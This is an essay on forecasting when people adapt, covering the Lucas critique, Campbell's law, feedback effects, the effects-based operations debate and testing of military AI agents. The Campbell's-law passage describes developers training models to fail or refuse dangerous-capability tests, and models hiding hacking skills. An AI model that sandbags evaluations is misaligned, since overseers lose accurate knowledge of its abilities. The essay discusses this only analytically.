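next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, chance)

The symbol θ (theta) stands for numbers that describe behaviour, such as how much of any extra income households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, then put a different policy into the equation without changing θ. Lucas pointed out that people had made the decisions behind θ while expecting the old policy. When the policy changes, their best decisions usually change too. A modeller therefore has to estimate how θ changes with the policy.

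His best-known example concerns inflation. In past data, economies seemed to produce more when inflation was higher, and some economists concluded that a government could buy lasting prosperity with permanent inflation. Lucas sets out a simple model in which this relationship is real but useless for that purpose. A firm sees the price of its own product rise, but can't tell at once whether its customers want more of it or whether all prices are going up. If inflation is higher than expected, firms partly mistake it for extra demand and produce more:

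output = normal output + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If k is 0.5 and people have expected 2 per cent inflation for years (these figures are invented), the data from those years will show 0.5 per cent more output for each extra point of inflation. A government might then aim for 5 per cent inflation and expect output to rise by 1.5 per cent. It will get some of that rise at first, but once people expect 5 per cent, actual and expected inflation are equal and output returns to normal.

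Ignoring people's expectations can also make a forecast too low. When a government offers a tax credit for investment, firms that think it will soon disappear have a reason to buy equipment immediately. Lucas considers a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. He calculates that its effect is about 4.5 times what earlier economists would have estimated by assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. He thinks a more realistic treatment of how long firms take to invest would reduce the ratio somewhat.

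Lucas also warned that good short-term forecasts are not a reason to trust a model's policy predictions. Forecasters kept their models accurate by correcting them whenever recent figures drifted from the predictions. These corrections work well for the next few months if behaviour changes slowly, but they don't show what would happen under a different policy. Similarly, a forecaster who extends the current trend in cyber attacks might be right about next quarter without knowing what would happen if a government restricted an AI model or gave it to defenders first.

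Lucas still thought economists could forecast people's responses if a government announced a rule and people understood it, because past experience shows how people react to known rules. He thought forecasting was hopeless when governments acted without any pattern. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". Other economists built on this. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a way to run simulations in which people's expectations adjust to each policy, and applies it to two existing models of the American economy.

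Economists also disputed how much the critique mattered in practice. Keynesian economists tested whether changes in policy had shifted people's behaviour in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. They generally concluded that such shifts were not the main explanation for the rise. An economist can accept that Lucas described a real mechanism and still find that its effect was small in a particular case.

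In the cyber example, if firms improve their monitoring and halve the chance that an intrusion escapes detection, from 0.4 to 0.2, the forecast falls from 3.0 to 1.5. If criminals instead double their attempts to 400, the forecast rises to 6.0.

### Measures that become targets

A measure can stop tracking a behaviour even if the behaviour itself stays the same. In the 1970s, Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to distort it, and the more its use distorts the activity it is supposed to track. Social scientists now call this Campbell's law.

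In one of his examples, officials in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, paid private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's test score improved, and they taught pupils the answers to questions that would be on the final test. A higher score had been a fair sign that a child had learned more, but under this scheme a score could rise without much learning. The contractors also spent lesson time on answers that were of no use outside the test.

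When a measure becomes a target, the harm can go well beyond making the measure inaccurate. Some American police departments came under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. According to a study by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick that Campbell cites, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. This improved the police's figures, but Skolnick believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they hadn't committed. In the Soviet Union, nail factories made the largest nails when planners set their targets by weight and the smallest when planners set them by number.

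Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he knew of exceptions. The American census and the index of living costs, for example, seemed relatively resistant to distortion. In Chicago, people trusted census figures more than vote counts, although officials took far more precautions against cheating in elections. Campbell thought this was because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently very little had depended on the census. He also noted that it took an outside evaluator to discover what the Texarkana contractors were doing, and he wanted programmes to build in such checks.

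AI test scores could easily have the same problem, since companies advertise high scores on some tests and may face restrictions if a model scores too high on others. A developer that wants to impress customers can train a model on tasks that resemble the benchmark. A developer that wants to stay below a danger threshold can train the model to refuse or fail the kinds of questions testers ask, while leaving most of its underlying ability intact. Even if nobody cheats deliberately, a team that tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score will tend to select for whatever raises the score.

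Forecasts of harm can go wrong because the link between a model's score and its ability can change without warning. Suppose that among older models, those that solved 60 per cent of a benchmark raised criminals' completion rate to 0.30. A newer model that developers trained heavily on similar problems might also solve 60 per cent but help criminals much less. If developers had trained a model to hide its hacking skills, a forecast based on its score would underestimate the harm.

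### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers use the predictions to decide what to pay or ask, which affects real prices, and the algorithms then use those prices to make their next predictions. In machine learning, this is called performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020.

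A prediction can change the outcome it describes. A house-price forecast may help to bring about the price it predicts, and a warning about cyber attacks, such as the British ministers' letter to business leaders, helps to prevent them if it works.

Sometimes a forecaster can allow for the effect of the forecast. In the cyber example, suppose that there would be 3.0 severe events if nobody published anything, and that firms react to a published forecast f by improving their defences in proportion to it:

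severe events = 3.0 − 0.5 × f

If the forecaster publishes 3.0, firms become more cautious and only 1.5 events occur. If the forecaster publishes 1.5 the next year, firms become slightly less cautious and 2.25 occur. But publishing 2.0 leads to 2.0 events, because 3.0 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.0. A forecaster who knows the equation can publish 2.0 immediately. One who doesn't know it, but publishes last year's result as each new forecast, will publish 3.0, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, getting closer to 2.0 each year.

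This depends on how strongly firms react. If they prevented 1.2 events for each event forecast, a forecast of 3.0 would lead them to prevent every event. The forecaster would then publish zero, the firms would drop their extra defences, and the next year would bring 3.0 events again. The only accurate forecast would be about 1.4, and the forecaster would never reach it by learning only from the previous year's error.

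If someone publishes a forecast of 3.0 events and only 1.5 occur, comparing firms that received the warning with similar firms that didn't could help show how much of the shortfall the warning caused.

### Interactions and feedback

When several things change together, their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Doubling the criminals' attempts alone adds 3.0 severe events to the original forecast of 3.0, and halving the escape rate alone removes 1.5. With both changes, the forecast stays at 3.0 instead of rising to 4.5, the total from adding the separate effects, because the better detection also applies to the extra attempts.

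| Step | Original forecast | Attempts double and detection improves |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 200 | 400 |
| Gain access | 100 | 200 |
| Complete the intrusion | 30 | 60 |
| Escape detection | 12 | 12 |
| Cause a severe loss | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The forecast of severe losses was right by accident. It was wrong by a factor of two on both of the quantities that changed, and the errors cancelled out. Checking only the number of severe losses would miss this, but checking the number of intrusions that firms detect would reveal it, because that number is 48 and the original forecast implied 18. The errors may also stop cancelling out. If criminals learn to get around the new monitoring and the escape rate returns to 0.4, severe losses will double to 6.0, while the original forecast will still give 3.0.

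Feedback is a further problem because it makes one step in the chain depend on another. Suppose 400 attempts set off more alarms than security staff can investigate, and the escape rate rises to 0.6, resulting in 9.0 severe events. Testing the AI model couldn't have revealed this rate, because it depends on how many staff the firms employ and how many attacks arrive at once. Feedback could also lower the rate if firms responded to the extra alarms by hiring more staff.

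The danger can change greatly even if the average number of severe losses stays the same. In the original example the attacks were independent, so severe losses would be spread fairly evenly over the years. Now suppose every firm uses the same piece of software, which has a serious flaw. Criminals exploit the flaw in only one year out of ten, but in that year they cause severe losses at 30 firms at once. The long-run average is still 3.0 a year, but a forecaster who looked only at recent years might see no losses and conclude that there was no risk.

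Kolt and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician, think that AI makes such cascades more likely. They draw on complexity theory, which studies systems whose many interacting parts produce patterns that are hard to infer from the parts alone. In one of their examples, a power cut disrupts the internet, and that disruption causes more power cuts. Companies build many AI products on the same few general-purpose models, so a flaw in one model can reach every product built on it. An attack that works against one system may also work against others with a similar design. Kolt and colleagues support this with research on other networks and early findings about AI models. This evidence makes cascades plausible, but it isn't enough to estimate how often they will happen or how large they will be. They also expect AI systems with few connections to other systems to pose less severe risks.

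In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Hugo Roger Paz (2025) criticises laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which sort AI systems into risk categories and impose stricter rules on the riskier ones. He argues that this approach treats risk as a fixed property of a system and companies as passive. He says companies will split up or relabel their products to avoid the stricter categories, and some of the harm will move to places where regulators aren't looking. He doesn't think better risk models can solve this, because the mistake is expecting harm to follow a stable path from the technology. He would still use risk assessment, as part of a wider study of how a rule changes everyone's behaviour.

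In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) uses evidence from students who drop out of engineering courses at his own university. Students must pass a chain of 14 courses in order, which takes at least seven semesters. A student who fails an early course is delayed and may then lose full enrolment status, which blocks access to other courses and causes more delay. Students who started during a period of both high inflation and long teacher strikes dropped out more often than the two effects added together would suggest.

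Paz also built a simulation in which artificial students decide which courses to take and whether to continue. Raising the pass rate or extending deadlines helped only modestly under the existing curriculum, but much more when he also shortened the chains of required courses. Some combinations backfired, because removing barriers without addressing students' lack of preparation could keep them at university longer without getting more of them to graduate.

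These findings illustrate interaction and feedback well, but they concern students at one university, and some concern simulated students whose rules of behaviour Paz chose, though he fitted them to real data. He applies the lessons to AI because, he argues, education and the AI industry share the same basic structure, including feedback, adaptation and effects out of proportion to their causes. That similarity is too general to be strong evidence that the lessons transfer, since feedback can dampen a shock in one system and make it worse in another. The Argentine data can't show how many AI companies would rearrange their products to avoid a rule, or how much harm would move elsewhere if they did. That evidence would have to come from companies that face such rules.

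Some researchers who study extreme AI risks still see a use for step-by-step chains. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps how six kinds of catastrophe could unfold, from the initial hazard to the final harm. He recommends traditional risk management for linear risks. For non-linear risks, where feedback and small failures combine in ways nobody foresees, he suggests methods that safety engineers developed for complex systems. Chin classes the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a linear risk, in which a malicious person uses a capable model to develop a weapon and releases it, injuring or killing many people.

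Deciding case by case whether an AI risk is linear or complex seems more useful than putting all AI risk in one category. But a risk that is linear in Chin's sense can still be hard to forecast. "Linear" describes the order of the steps, and the probability of each step can still change if an attacker picks a different weapon or a government restricts the sale of materials.

### Does this make forecasting impossible?

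Some things can still be predicted in an open environment, and insurers do this routinely. If 100,000 drivers each have a 5 per cent chance of making a claim in a given year, an insurer should expect 5,000 claims. If the claims are independent, the total will fall within about 135 of that figure in 19 years out of 20, even though the insurer doesn't know which drivers will crash. Epidemiologists similarly forecast the size of an outbreak without predicting who will infect whom, and their models can account for people going out less when deaths rise. The causes above also limit these methods. A hailstorm that damages thousands of cars at once makes the insurer's predicted range far too narrow, and an epidemiologist can misjudge how many people will stay at home.

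Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, offers a way to predict adaptation. Suppose an attack costs a criminal 20 and brings in 100 if the firm hasn't patched its systems, and nothing if it has. Criminals can't tell in advance which firms have patched. Patching costs a firm 10, and a successful attack costs it 100. Attacks are profitable on average as long as fewer than 80 per cent of firms have patched, and patching is worth the money as long as criminals attack more than 10 per cent of firms. Neither side has a reason to change when 80 per cent of firms have patched and criminals attack 10 per cent. Since one in five of those attacks succeeds, 2 per cent of firms become victims.

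Now an AI tool cuts the cost of an attack from 20 to 10. At first, the same share of firms is patched, so an attack on a randomly chosen firm still brings in 20 on average, and criminals attack as many firms as they can. If they reach all of them, 20 per cent become victims. This gives firms a strong reason to patch, and the balance returns only when 90 per cent have done so. Criminals again attack 10 per cent of firms, but only one attack in ten succeeds, so 1 per cent of firms become victims.

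In this model, the AI tool makes harm ten times worse in the short run and halves it in the long run. Both results follow from how people adapt, and an analyst could have worked them out in advance. But they depend heavily on the assumptions. If many small firms couldn't afford to patch, or if criminals could easily identify the unpatched ones, the long-run improvement might never come. The model also doesn't show how long firms take to reach the equilibrium, and a great deal of damage could occur in the meantime.

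A critic of a forecast therefore has to specify which causal link will change, in which direction, by how much and how soon. A forecaster can't revise an estimate knowing only that criminals will respond, but can if the critic predicts that they will double their attempts within a year because each one now costs half as much. The forecaster can then replace 200 with 400, and a count of attempts a year later can prove the critic wrong. By this standard, Lucas's criticism of the tax-credit estimates is very useful, because it shows that they were too low and roughly by how much. The account of the Kenyan union is also fairly specific, although the evidence for it is weaker. Paz's criticism of risk-based regulation identifies which companies will respond and in which direction harm will move, but not how much harm will move or how soon.

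A forecaster who keeps the number of attempts at 200 is predicting that criminals won't respond, and should also explain why. That prediction may be reasonable over a few weeks, because criminals need time to recruit people and set up new attacks, but it is much harder to defend over several years.

The hardest cases are those without a precedent. Lucas thought economists could learn how people respond to a familiar kind of policy, but he doubted that anyone could accurately reconstruct how firms had responded to an American investment tax credit in 1962. The credit was new, so firms had no experience from which to judge how long it would last, and economists couldn't tell what the firms had expected. Forecasters are often in the same position when they try to predict how criminals and defenders will respond to a new AI capability. They may have good reasons to think that both will change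 their behaviour, but no earlier case from which to estimate who will change first.

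## What happened when armed forces planned by predicted effects?

An army can be certain that its opponent will respond to an attack, whereas firms and criminals may not respond to a new AI model. From the 1990s, American planners tried to forecast opponents' responses with a method called effects-based operations (EBO). They chose the effect they wanted on an opponent, such as a government's surrender, and worked back to the actions they expected to cause it. In 2008 a senior general banned the method from his command because he thought nobody could make the predictions it required. Air Force officers defended it, and both sides cited some of the same wars as evidence.

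### Attacking systems instead of targets

The method grew out of the American-led air campaign against Iraq in 1991. Two US Air Force officers, John Warden and David Deptula, wanted planners to ask how to stop a whole system from functioning instead of working through a list of things to destroy. For example, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* (2008), shutting down Iraq's air defences by attacking the electricity grid took far less time and effort than destroying every radar, missile battery and gun would have.

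*Effects-Based Operations* (Davis, 2001), a study for the research institute RAND, defines effects-based operations (EBO) as operations planned by considering "the full range of direct, indirect, and cascading effects" of military, diplomatic, psychological and economic action. Under this definition, planners may achieve these effects "with different degrees of probability". Davis traces the enthusiasm for EBO to the Vietnam War, where young Air Force officers were appalled by how pointlessly their commanders used air power.

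A direct effect results from the action with no intermediate step, as when a bomb destroys a transformer. An indirect effect results through an intermediate step, as when a radar loses power because the transformer was destroyed. Cascading effects spread through a system and often into others. For example, destroying a central headquarters can leave many units in the field without orders.

Davis also separates physical effects from behavioural ones. Delaying an army by destroying a bridge is a physical effect, while demoralising its soldiers or persuading its government to give in is a behavioural one. Warden and Deptula's original examples were mostly physical, but some supporters of EBO hoped to subtly influence enemy leaders' decisions.

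### What Joint Forces Command added

US Joint Forces Command, which developed ideas and training for all the American services, began building its own version of EBO in late 2000. Its *Joint Forces Command Glossary* calls EBO "a process for obtaining a desired strategic outcome" and, unlike Davis, doesn't mention probability.

The command's version relied on two techniques. In system-of-systems analysis, staff studied an opponent as a set of connected political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information systems, which they mapped as nodes and links. In operational net assessment, they used this knowledge to identify the opponent's vulnerabilities and the actions that would exploit them. Suppose planners want a government to stop arming a militia. They might map the officials, banks and roads involved, predict that freezing one bank's accounts would turn a minister against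 the policy, and then look for a further action that would persuade the rest of the cabinet.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general and the method's most persistent opponent, collected the command's claims in *EBO: No Baby in the Bathwater* (2009). The command's staff claimed that operational net assessment would identify the correct nodes and links to attack, and that system-of-systems analysis would force an opponent to "choose only options that we make available". This goes far beyond estimating what an opponent will probably do. In the invented case, the minister would have to turn against the policy and could not use another bank or ask a foreign ally for cash instead.

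Van Riper objected that the links in a society are often hard to see and keep changing, unlike the cables in a power grid. If planners destroy a node, people may find ways to work without it. He also argued that the effects of an action could spread through such a system in more ways than any computer could follow.

Planners also needed to know whether their actions were working. A measure of performance records whether a unit did its task, for example by counting the patrols it sent out. A measure of effectiveness records whether the situation changed as planners wanted, for example whether residents began to report hidden bombs.

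### Mattis's objections

James Mattis, a Marine general, took charge of Joint Forces Command in November 2007. In August 2008, he ordered the command to stop using or promoting effects-based operations (EBO), system-of-systems analysis and operational net assessment. Three of the premises he set out in the order, *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, bear directly on prediction.

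One objection is that the enemy is "smart and adaptive". Mattis called effects-based thinking an intellectual Maginot Line, after the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. An opponent who can guess what the planners expect has a reason to do something else. This is a strong objection to any plan that needs one particular reaction, but a weaker one to a plan that would work under several different reactions.

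Mattis also held that accurate prediction is scientifically impossible because every operating environment is dynamic and has an infinite number of variables. The conclusion doesn't follow, since insurers can forecast their total claims even though countless things affect each driver. Having many variables makes a forecast unreliable only if the forecaster has left out some that can greatly change the result. Omitted variables often have that much effect in war, where one commander's decision to hide his forces in a city may matter more than everything in the model.

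His third premise about prediction is that what works or fails in one theatre of war will not necessarily do the same in another. The Kenyan teacher trial had the same problem of external validity. In *Combat Proven*, Carpenter and Andrews (2009), two Air Force colonels, used this premise to argue against him. They asked why a commander would rule out a method everywhere if no method suits every theatre.

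Mattis also complained that the method led headquarters to demand more information and manage subordinates too closely, and that many officers couldn't understand its language. He preferred to tell subordinates the purpose of an operation, let them decide how to achieve it, and adjust through "constant feedback loops". Commanders who work this way still have to guess how the enemy will react, but a wrong guess does less harm because someone close to the fighting can change the plan.

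Mattis still thought the method had improved targeting against "well-defined, closed systems such as power grids, road networks, or railway infrastructure", and he kept the analysis of nodes for that purpose. He considered war as a whole an open system, because people with wills of their own keep changing it. Van Riper made almost the same distinction. He thought the method worked on man-made systems with a fixed, tightly connected structure, such as air defences, but was of little use against economies or social groups.

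The distinction is useful, but whether a system is closed depends partly on which effect the planner wants to predict. An engineer may know exactly which districts will lose power if a substation fails. But how long the blackout lasts depends on repair crews and spare parts, and whether it turns residents against their government depends on what they think of the people who caused it. Davis's definition, under which a target system is closed if it "cannot effectively draw on outside resources to change", allows for this better than Mattis's list of examples.

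### How much does Lebanon prove?

Mattis's main example of failure was Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah, an armed movement based in Lebanon. A study by the US Army's Combined Arms Center found that supporters of EBO in the Israeli army had come to believe that precision air attacks on critical military systems could completely immobilise an enemy, with few or no ground troops needed. It also found that the new planning methods and terms produced unclear orders, which commanders interpreted differently. Mattis cites several post-war assessments to argue that relying too heavily on EBO was one of the main reasons for what he calls Israel's defeat.

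This is reasonable evidence that some Israeli officers believed a bad forecast and that it influenced their plans, but it is weaker evidence against the method. Mattis acknowledges that the army performed poorly for several reasons, including neglected training for combined air and ground fighting. He blames EBO for the neglect, but an army can neglect training for many other reasons. A reader commenting on the memorandum in Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations (Updated)* (2008) put more of the blame on Israel's civilian leaders.

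Even if EBO did contribute, it may have done so because planners wrongly predicted that Hezbollah would stop functioning, or because subordinates didn't understand their orders. Only the first is a failure of prediction, and clearer writing would have done much to fix the second. One war can't show which explanation is right, because no similar army fought the same enemy by another method. The US Army also had an interest in the lesson that ground troops remain necessary, although that doesn't make its study wrong.

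### The Air Force replies

Air Force writers mostly agreed that Joint Forces Command's version was bad, but they denied that it was theirs. Carpenter and Andrews argued that the command had ruined a useful idea "by promising unattainable predictability" and tying it to computer modelling. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013) says that the command added the two techniques to EBO over the Air Force's objections. Deptula complained that the command's staff had produced a checklist of dozens of steps.

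The written record partly supports them. Air Force doctrine from 2007, the year before Mattis's order, described war as a clash of complex adaptive systems in which cause and effect are often hard to trace. *Maligned and misunderstood* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009), by a retired Air Force officer, quotes several similar warnings from joint doctrine. But it also concedes that Air Force doctrine explained the concept well only from 2004, and joint doctrine only from 2006. Until then, supporters had taught their own versions with no agreed definitions. So it is hard to say that Joint Forces Command departed from a single original idea.

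In defending EBO, Carpenter and Andrews describe it as understanding the objective, considering possible courses of action, and linking tasks to the objective through the effects they create. Few officers would disagree with that, and Van Riper thought Warden and Deptula could just as well have called the same idea "outcome-based" or "intent-based". This more modest version is easier to defend because it makes fewer predictions, but for the same reason its success would be weak evidence of whether planners can forecast an enemy's reactions.

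Carpenter and Andrews called EBO "combat proven", citing the 1991 Gulf campaign and NATO's 1999 air war against Serbia over Kosovo. Mattis listed both as cases where precision attacks alone had proved ineffective. Carpenter and Andrews answered that this is a pointless standard, since no force fights with one instrument alone. They are right, but the use of other instruments also makes it difficult to credit the victories to EBO. Davis notes that the Americans had so many aircraft and weapons in the Gulf that they attacked virtually every kind of target. That campaign therefore didn't test whether choosing targets by their predicted effects works better than attacking everything.

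NATO's Kosovo campaign achieved its aim, but it is a poor example of successful prediction. According to Davis, almost all of NATO's top officials expected the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to give in as soon as the bombing began. He gave in only later, and Davis thinks visible preparations for a large ground offensive may have influenced him. If so, the officials may also have been wrong about why he would yield.

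Rivalry between the services made the argument more heated. Some army officers saw EBO as a way to win money for the Air Force, and some airmen suspected Mattis of trying to restrict air power. But opinion didn't divide neatly by service. In *Effects-Based Operations*, McIntyre (2006), an Air Force lieutenant colonel, concluded that the method fails at the level of a whole theatre of war, where a commander has to predict human behaviour.

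McIntyre's historical case is Germany's submarine war against Britain from 1914. In November of that year, a German submarine got into the British naval base at Scapa Flow but found no battleships, and its crew had to scuttle it while trying to escape. The raid still alarmed the British enough that they temporarily abandoned their blockade positions in the North Sea, which nobody in Germany had planned. German officers then reasoned that the threat of submarines might also frighten neutral merchant ships away from Britain and starve its economy. They saw the danger of drawing neutral countries into the war but thought they could manage it by publishing a warning. The warning drew strong protests from neutral governments, led by the United States, which entered the war against Germany in 1917.

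The German planners had thought of the effect that hurt them, but misjudged how well they could control it. A longer list of possible effects wouldn't have prevented this failure, which makes it more worrying than an oversight. But McIntyre chose the case to illustrate the danger, so it doesn't show how often such plans go wrong. Weather forecasters use nonlinear equations to make useful predictions several days ahead, so he also goes too far in arguing that analysis is linear by definition and can never handle a complex adaptive system.

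### Predicting a range

Some supporters of EBO had built uncertainty into the method years before Mattis's order. Davis devoted a chapter to "lessons in humility", which listed failed forecasts, including the American expectation that Iraqis would overthrow Saddam Hussein after the 1991 war. He wanted analysts to give commanders a most likely, a best and a worst outcome, with the best and worst set by judgement at roughly 90 per cent limits.

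In one of his examples, a defender wants to use air attacks to stop an invading army. Conventional models assume that the invaders will keep advancing until they have taken very heavy losses. Davis treats their breaking point as uncertain because it depends on factors such as morale and cohesion. Concentrating the attacks on the front of the column is then a good bet, since it is unlikely to do much worse than the usual approach and might stop the army far sooner. If the defender also has to put ground troops in the invaders' path, many of them could die in the worst case, and a sensible commander might refuse to send them. The commander can make both decisions without knowing when the invaders will break.

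In *Complexity, Networking, and Effects-Based Operations*, Smith (2005), then at the aircraft and weapons maker Boeing, argues that a single complex step, such as a human decision, makes a whole process complex, but that many of the other steps may still be simple. An analyst can calculate those and use the results to narrow the range of possible outcomes. For instance, an opponent's sensors and equipment limit what its commanders can know, so an analyst who knows those limits can rule out some reactions without knowing what the commanders are thinking. Smith says that the aim is to describe a range and that no definitive answer is possible.

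These proposals show that planners can use EBO without promising certainty. But neither Davis nor Smith shows that the ranges would be accurate or tests them against past forecasts. Smith's account of how effects build up is also doubtful. He traces a chain from killing a sniper, to driving insurgents out of a neighbourhood, to progress in a global war on terrorism, and calls the results at each level "essentially additive". But if clearing one neighbourhood moves the insurgents into the next, or angers people who then join them, many local successes could produce little overall progress.

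### Measuring whether it worked

A planner who can't predict an effect might still notice it and adjust, as Mattis recommended, but some of the effects that matter most are hard to observe. McIntyre points out that a commander can tell whether troops have taken a hill but can almost never be certain of having produced an intangible effect, such as breaking an enemy's will. He thinks the Vietnam War showed how difficult it is to infer strategic effects from the numbers that field units report.

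Bill Moore, who had trained in effects-based operations, wrote in Small Wars Journal that their measures were among their worst features. He had noticed that everyone assumed their own actions were causing the effects. This assumption can be very misleading. Suppose insurgent attacks in a district fall from 40 a month to 25 after an army starts patrolling there. Over the same period, attacks in a similar district without patrols fall from 42 to 28, perhaps because of the weather. If the patrolled district had followed the same trend, it would have had about 27 attacks, so the patrols may have prevented two attacks a month rather than 15.

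A drop in attacks is hard to interpret even when districts are compared. Attacks may fall because the insurgents are losing, or because they now control the area and have nobody left to fight. A headquarters that rewards officers for lower figures will also invite the distortions that Campbell described in schools and police departments.

Moore thought American forces in Iraq made a related mistake when they treated the insurgency like a power grid and tried to defeat it by killing or capturing its most important members. They could count the people they removed, but he believed protecting and controlling the population did much more to reduce the violence. This is one practitioner's judgement, written during the war.

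DeWees, a US Air Force captain who studied decision-making, adds in *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem* (2018) that people asked about an action's effect tend to answer an easier question. They may report the effect they hoped for, or only what they can see at the time. He also says people overestimate how much fear an enemy will feel and underestimate its anger, which makes the enemy more likely to keep fighting. He proposes using AI to measure emotions from voices, faces and text over longer periods and wider areas. If this worked, it might correct some wishful thinking, but it wouldn't show that a particular attack had caused the fear or that a frightened person would stop fighting.

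### Which predictions came true?

The best evidence on which effects planners could predict comes from the war that made the method famous. Davis compares what the air planners of 1991 intended with what happened, drawing mainly on the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a detailed study of the campaign. These are some of his entries:

| Target | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Shut down the national grid with little lasting damage | The grid shut down quickly, with some unintended damage |
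| Railways and bridges | Cut supply lines to Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait | All the bridges fell, but the Iraqis found ways round and the effect was short |
| Republican Guard, Iraq's elite troops | Destroy it as a fighting force | Much less effect than intended, though the attacks may have pinned it down |
| Leadership and communications | Disrupt the government and isolate Saddam Hussein | Communications much reduced but not cut; disruption unknown |
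| Nuclear programme | Destroy it for the long term | The attacks merely "inconvenienced" it |

The predictions were most accurate where a physical effect followed quickly from the attack. Bridges were also physical targets, and Mattis counted road and rail networks as closed systems, but the planners wanted to stop supplies, which depended on what Iraqi soldiers did after the bridges fell. This fits the view in Jobbágy's doctoral thesis, *From Effects-Based Operations to Effects-Based Force* (2009), that people can readily trace an effect to its cause only when the two are closely linked. The entry on communications also casts doubt on the claim in *The Assault on EBO* that Iraq's command network "no longer existed" by the first morning.

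Planning by predicted effects can also fail when the target is physical, as it did with Iraq's nuclear programme. Before and during the war, American intelligence failed to discover how extensive Iraq's weapons programmes were. Planners therefore couldn't target much of what they wanted to destroy, however well they could predict the damage a bomb would do to a building.

Some behavioural effects did occur. Iraq's air force didn't engage and eventually fled to Iran, and many front-line troops lost the will to fight and waited to surrender. Planners can more easily foresee that soldiers will become demoralised under weeks of bombing than what a head of government will concede, because the soldiers have few options and a government usually has many. But this is only one case, and Iraq was heavily outmatched, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

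Mattis's criticism of the machinery his command had built still stands, because the method's defenders largely agreed with it. His point about adaptation also holds for plans that depend on how a government or a population will react, and Air Force doctrine had already acknowledged much of it. His broader claim that accurate prediction is impossible is too strong, as the Iraqi power grid shows. Davis's approach is still a reasonable way to plan when behaviour is uncertain, provided that the real outcome usually falls within the analyst's range. To check this, planners would have to write down their forecasts beforehand and compare them with what happened, including the forecasts for campaigns they won.

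## Can testing show how military AI will perform in the field?

Armed forces have to predict how their own equipment will behave in war, as well as how an enemy will. To predict how equipment will behave, they rely on test and evaluation (T and E), in which they systematically collect and judge evidence on whether a system works and is safe to field. In June 2026, the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how much confidence current methods can justify in such systems.

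### Developmental and operational tests

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its requirements while engineers are still building it. If the system recognises vehicles, the engineers might show it images that it didn't see in training and count its mistakes. In operational testing, military users operate the system in conditions like those of its intended use. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that is inaccurate in the cold because it has no training data from below-freezing weather. A developmental test would miss this problem if its images came from the same warm places as the training data, but an operational test in winter could find it.

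Testing in real conditions can also show how users react. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had an AI program that easily beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights. Testers then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off. Many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the team in simulation led the pilots to shut it down, according to Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The simulation may have measured the program's fighting skill correctly, but it didn't test whether a pilot would let it fly that way.

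This sequence of tests suits systems that rarely change. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, said at the same event that the Air Force used to upgrade some of its software every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. AI may need updates within hours or days, especially in a war. He suggested that combat units might need their own trained testers, because they couldn't send every update back to a central facility.

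### The argument between a test and a decision

An assurance case sets out why people should trust a system. It contains claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence that bears on those claims, and an argument for why evidence from testing supports claims about how the system will perform in the field. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part for AI agents.

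Suppose the claim is that a vehicle-recognition system makes mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. If it makes none in 299 trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident of the claim, because a system with a 1 per cent error rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

Safety engineers often need much lower failure rates. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), an AI Now Institute paper, reproduces a scale whose strictest level allows a safety function to fail at most 0.01 per cent of the time. Showing a rate that low in the same way would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

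Even 30,000 perfect trials would be evidence only about the system in the test. Using them to predict performance in the field also requires that the trials were independent of each other, that they included the kinds of vehicles and weather found in the field, and that the system has not changed since it was tested.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the methods rely on, sorted them into four groups, and compared them with the properties of AI agents. An agent here is an AI model with software that lets it remember, use tools and act over many steps.

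| Group | What established tests assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try a sample from each | Agents act in long sequences, so similar requests can lead to very different actions |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose what to look up while they work |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | Agents can gain tools and helper agents after certification |
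| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour while the software stays the same |
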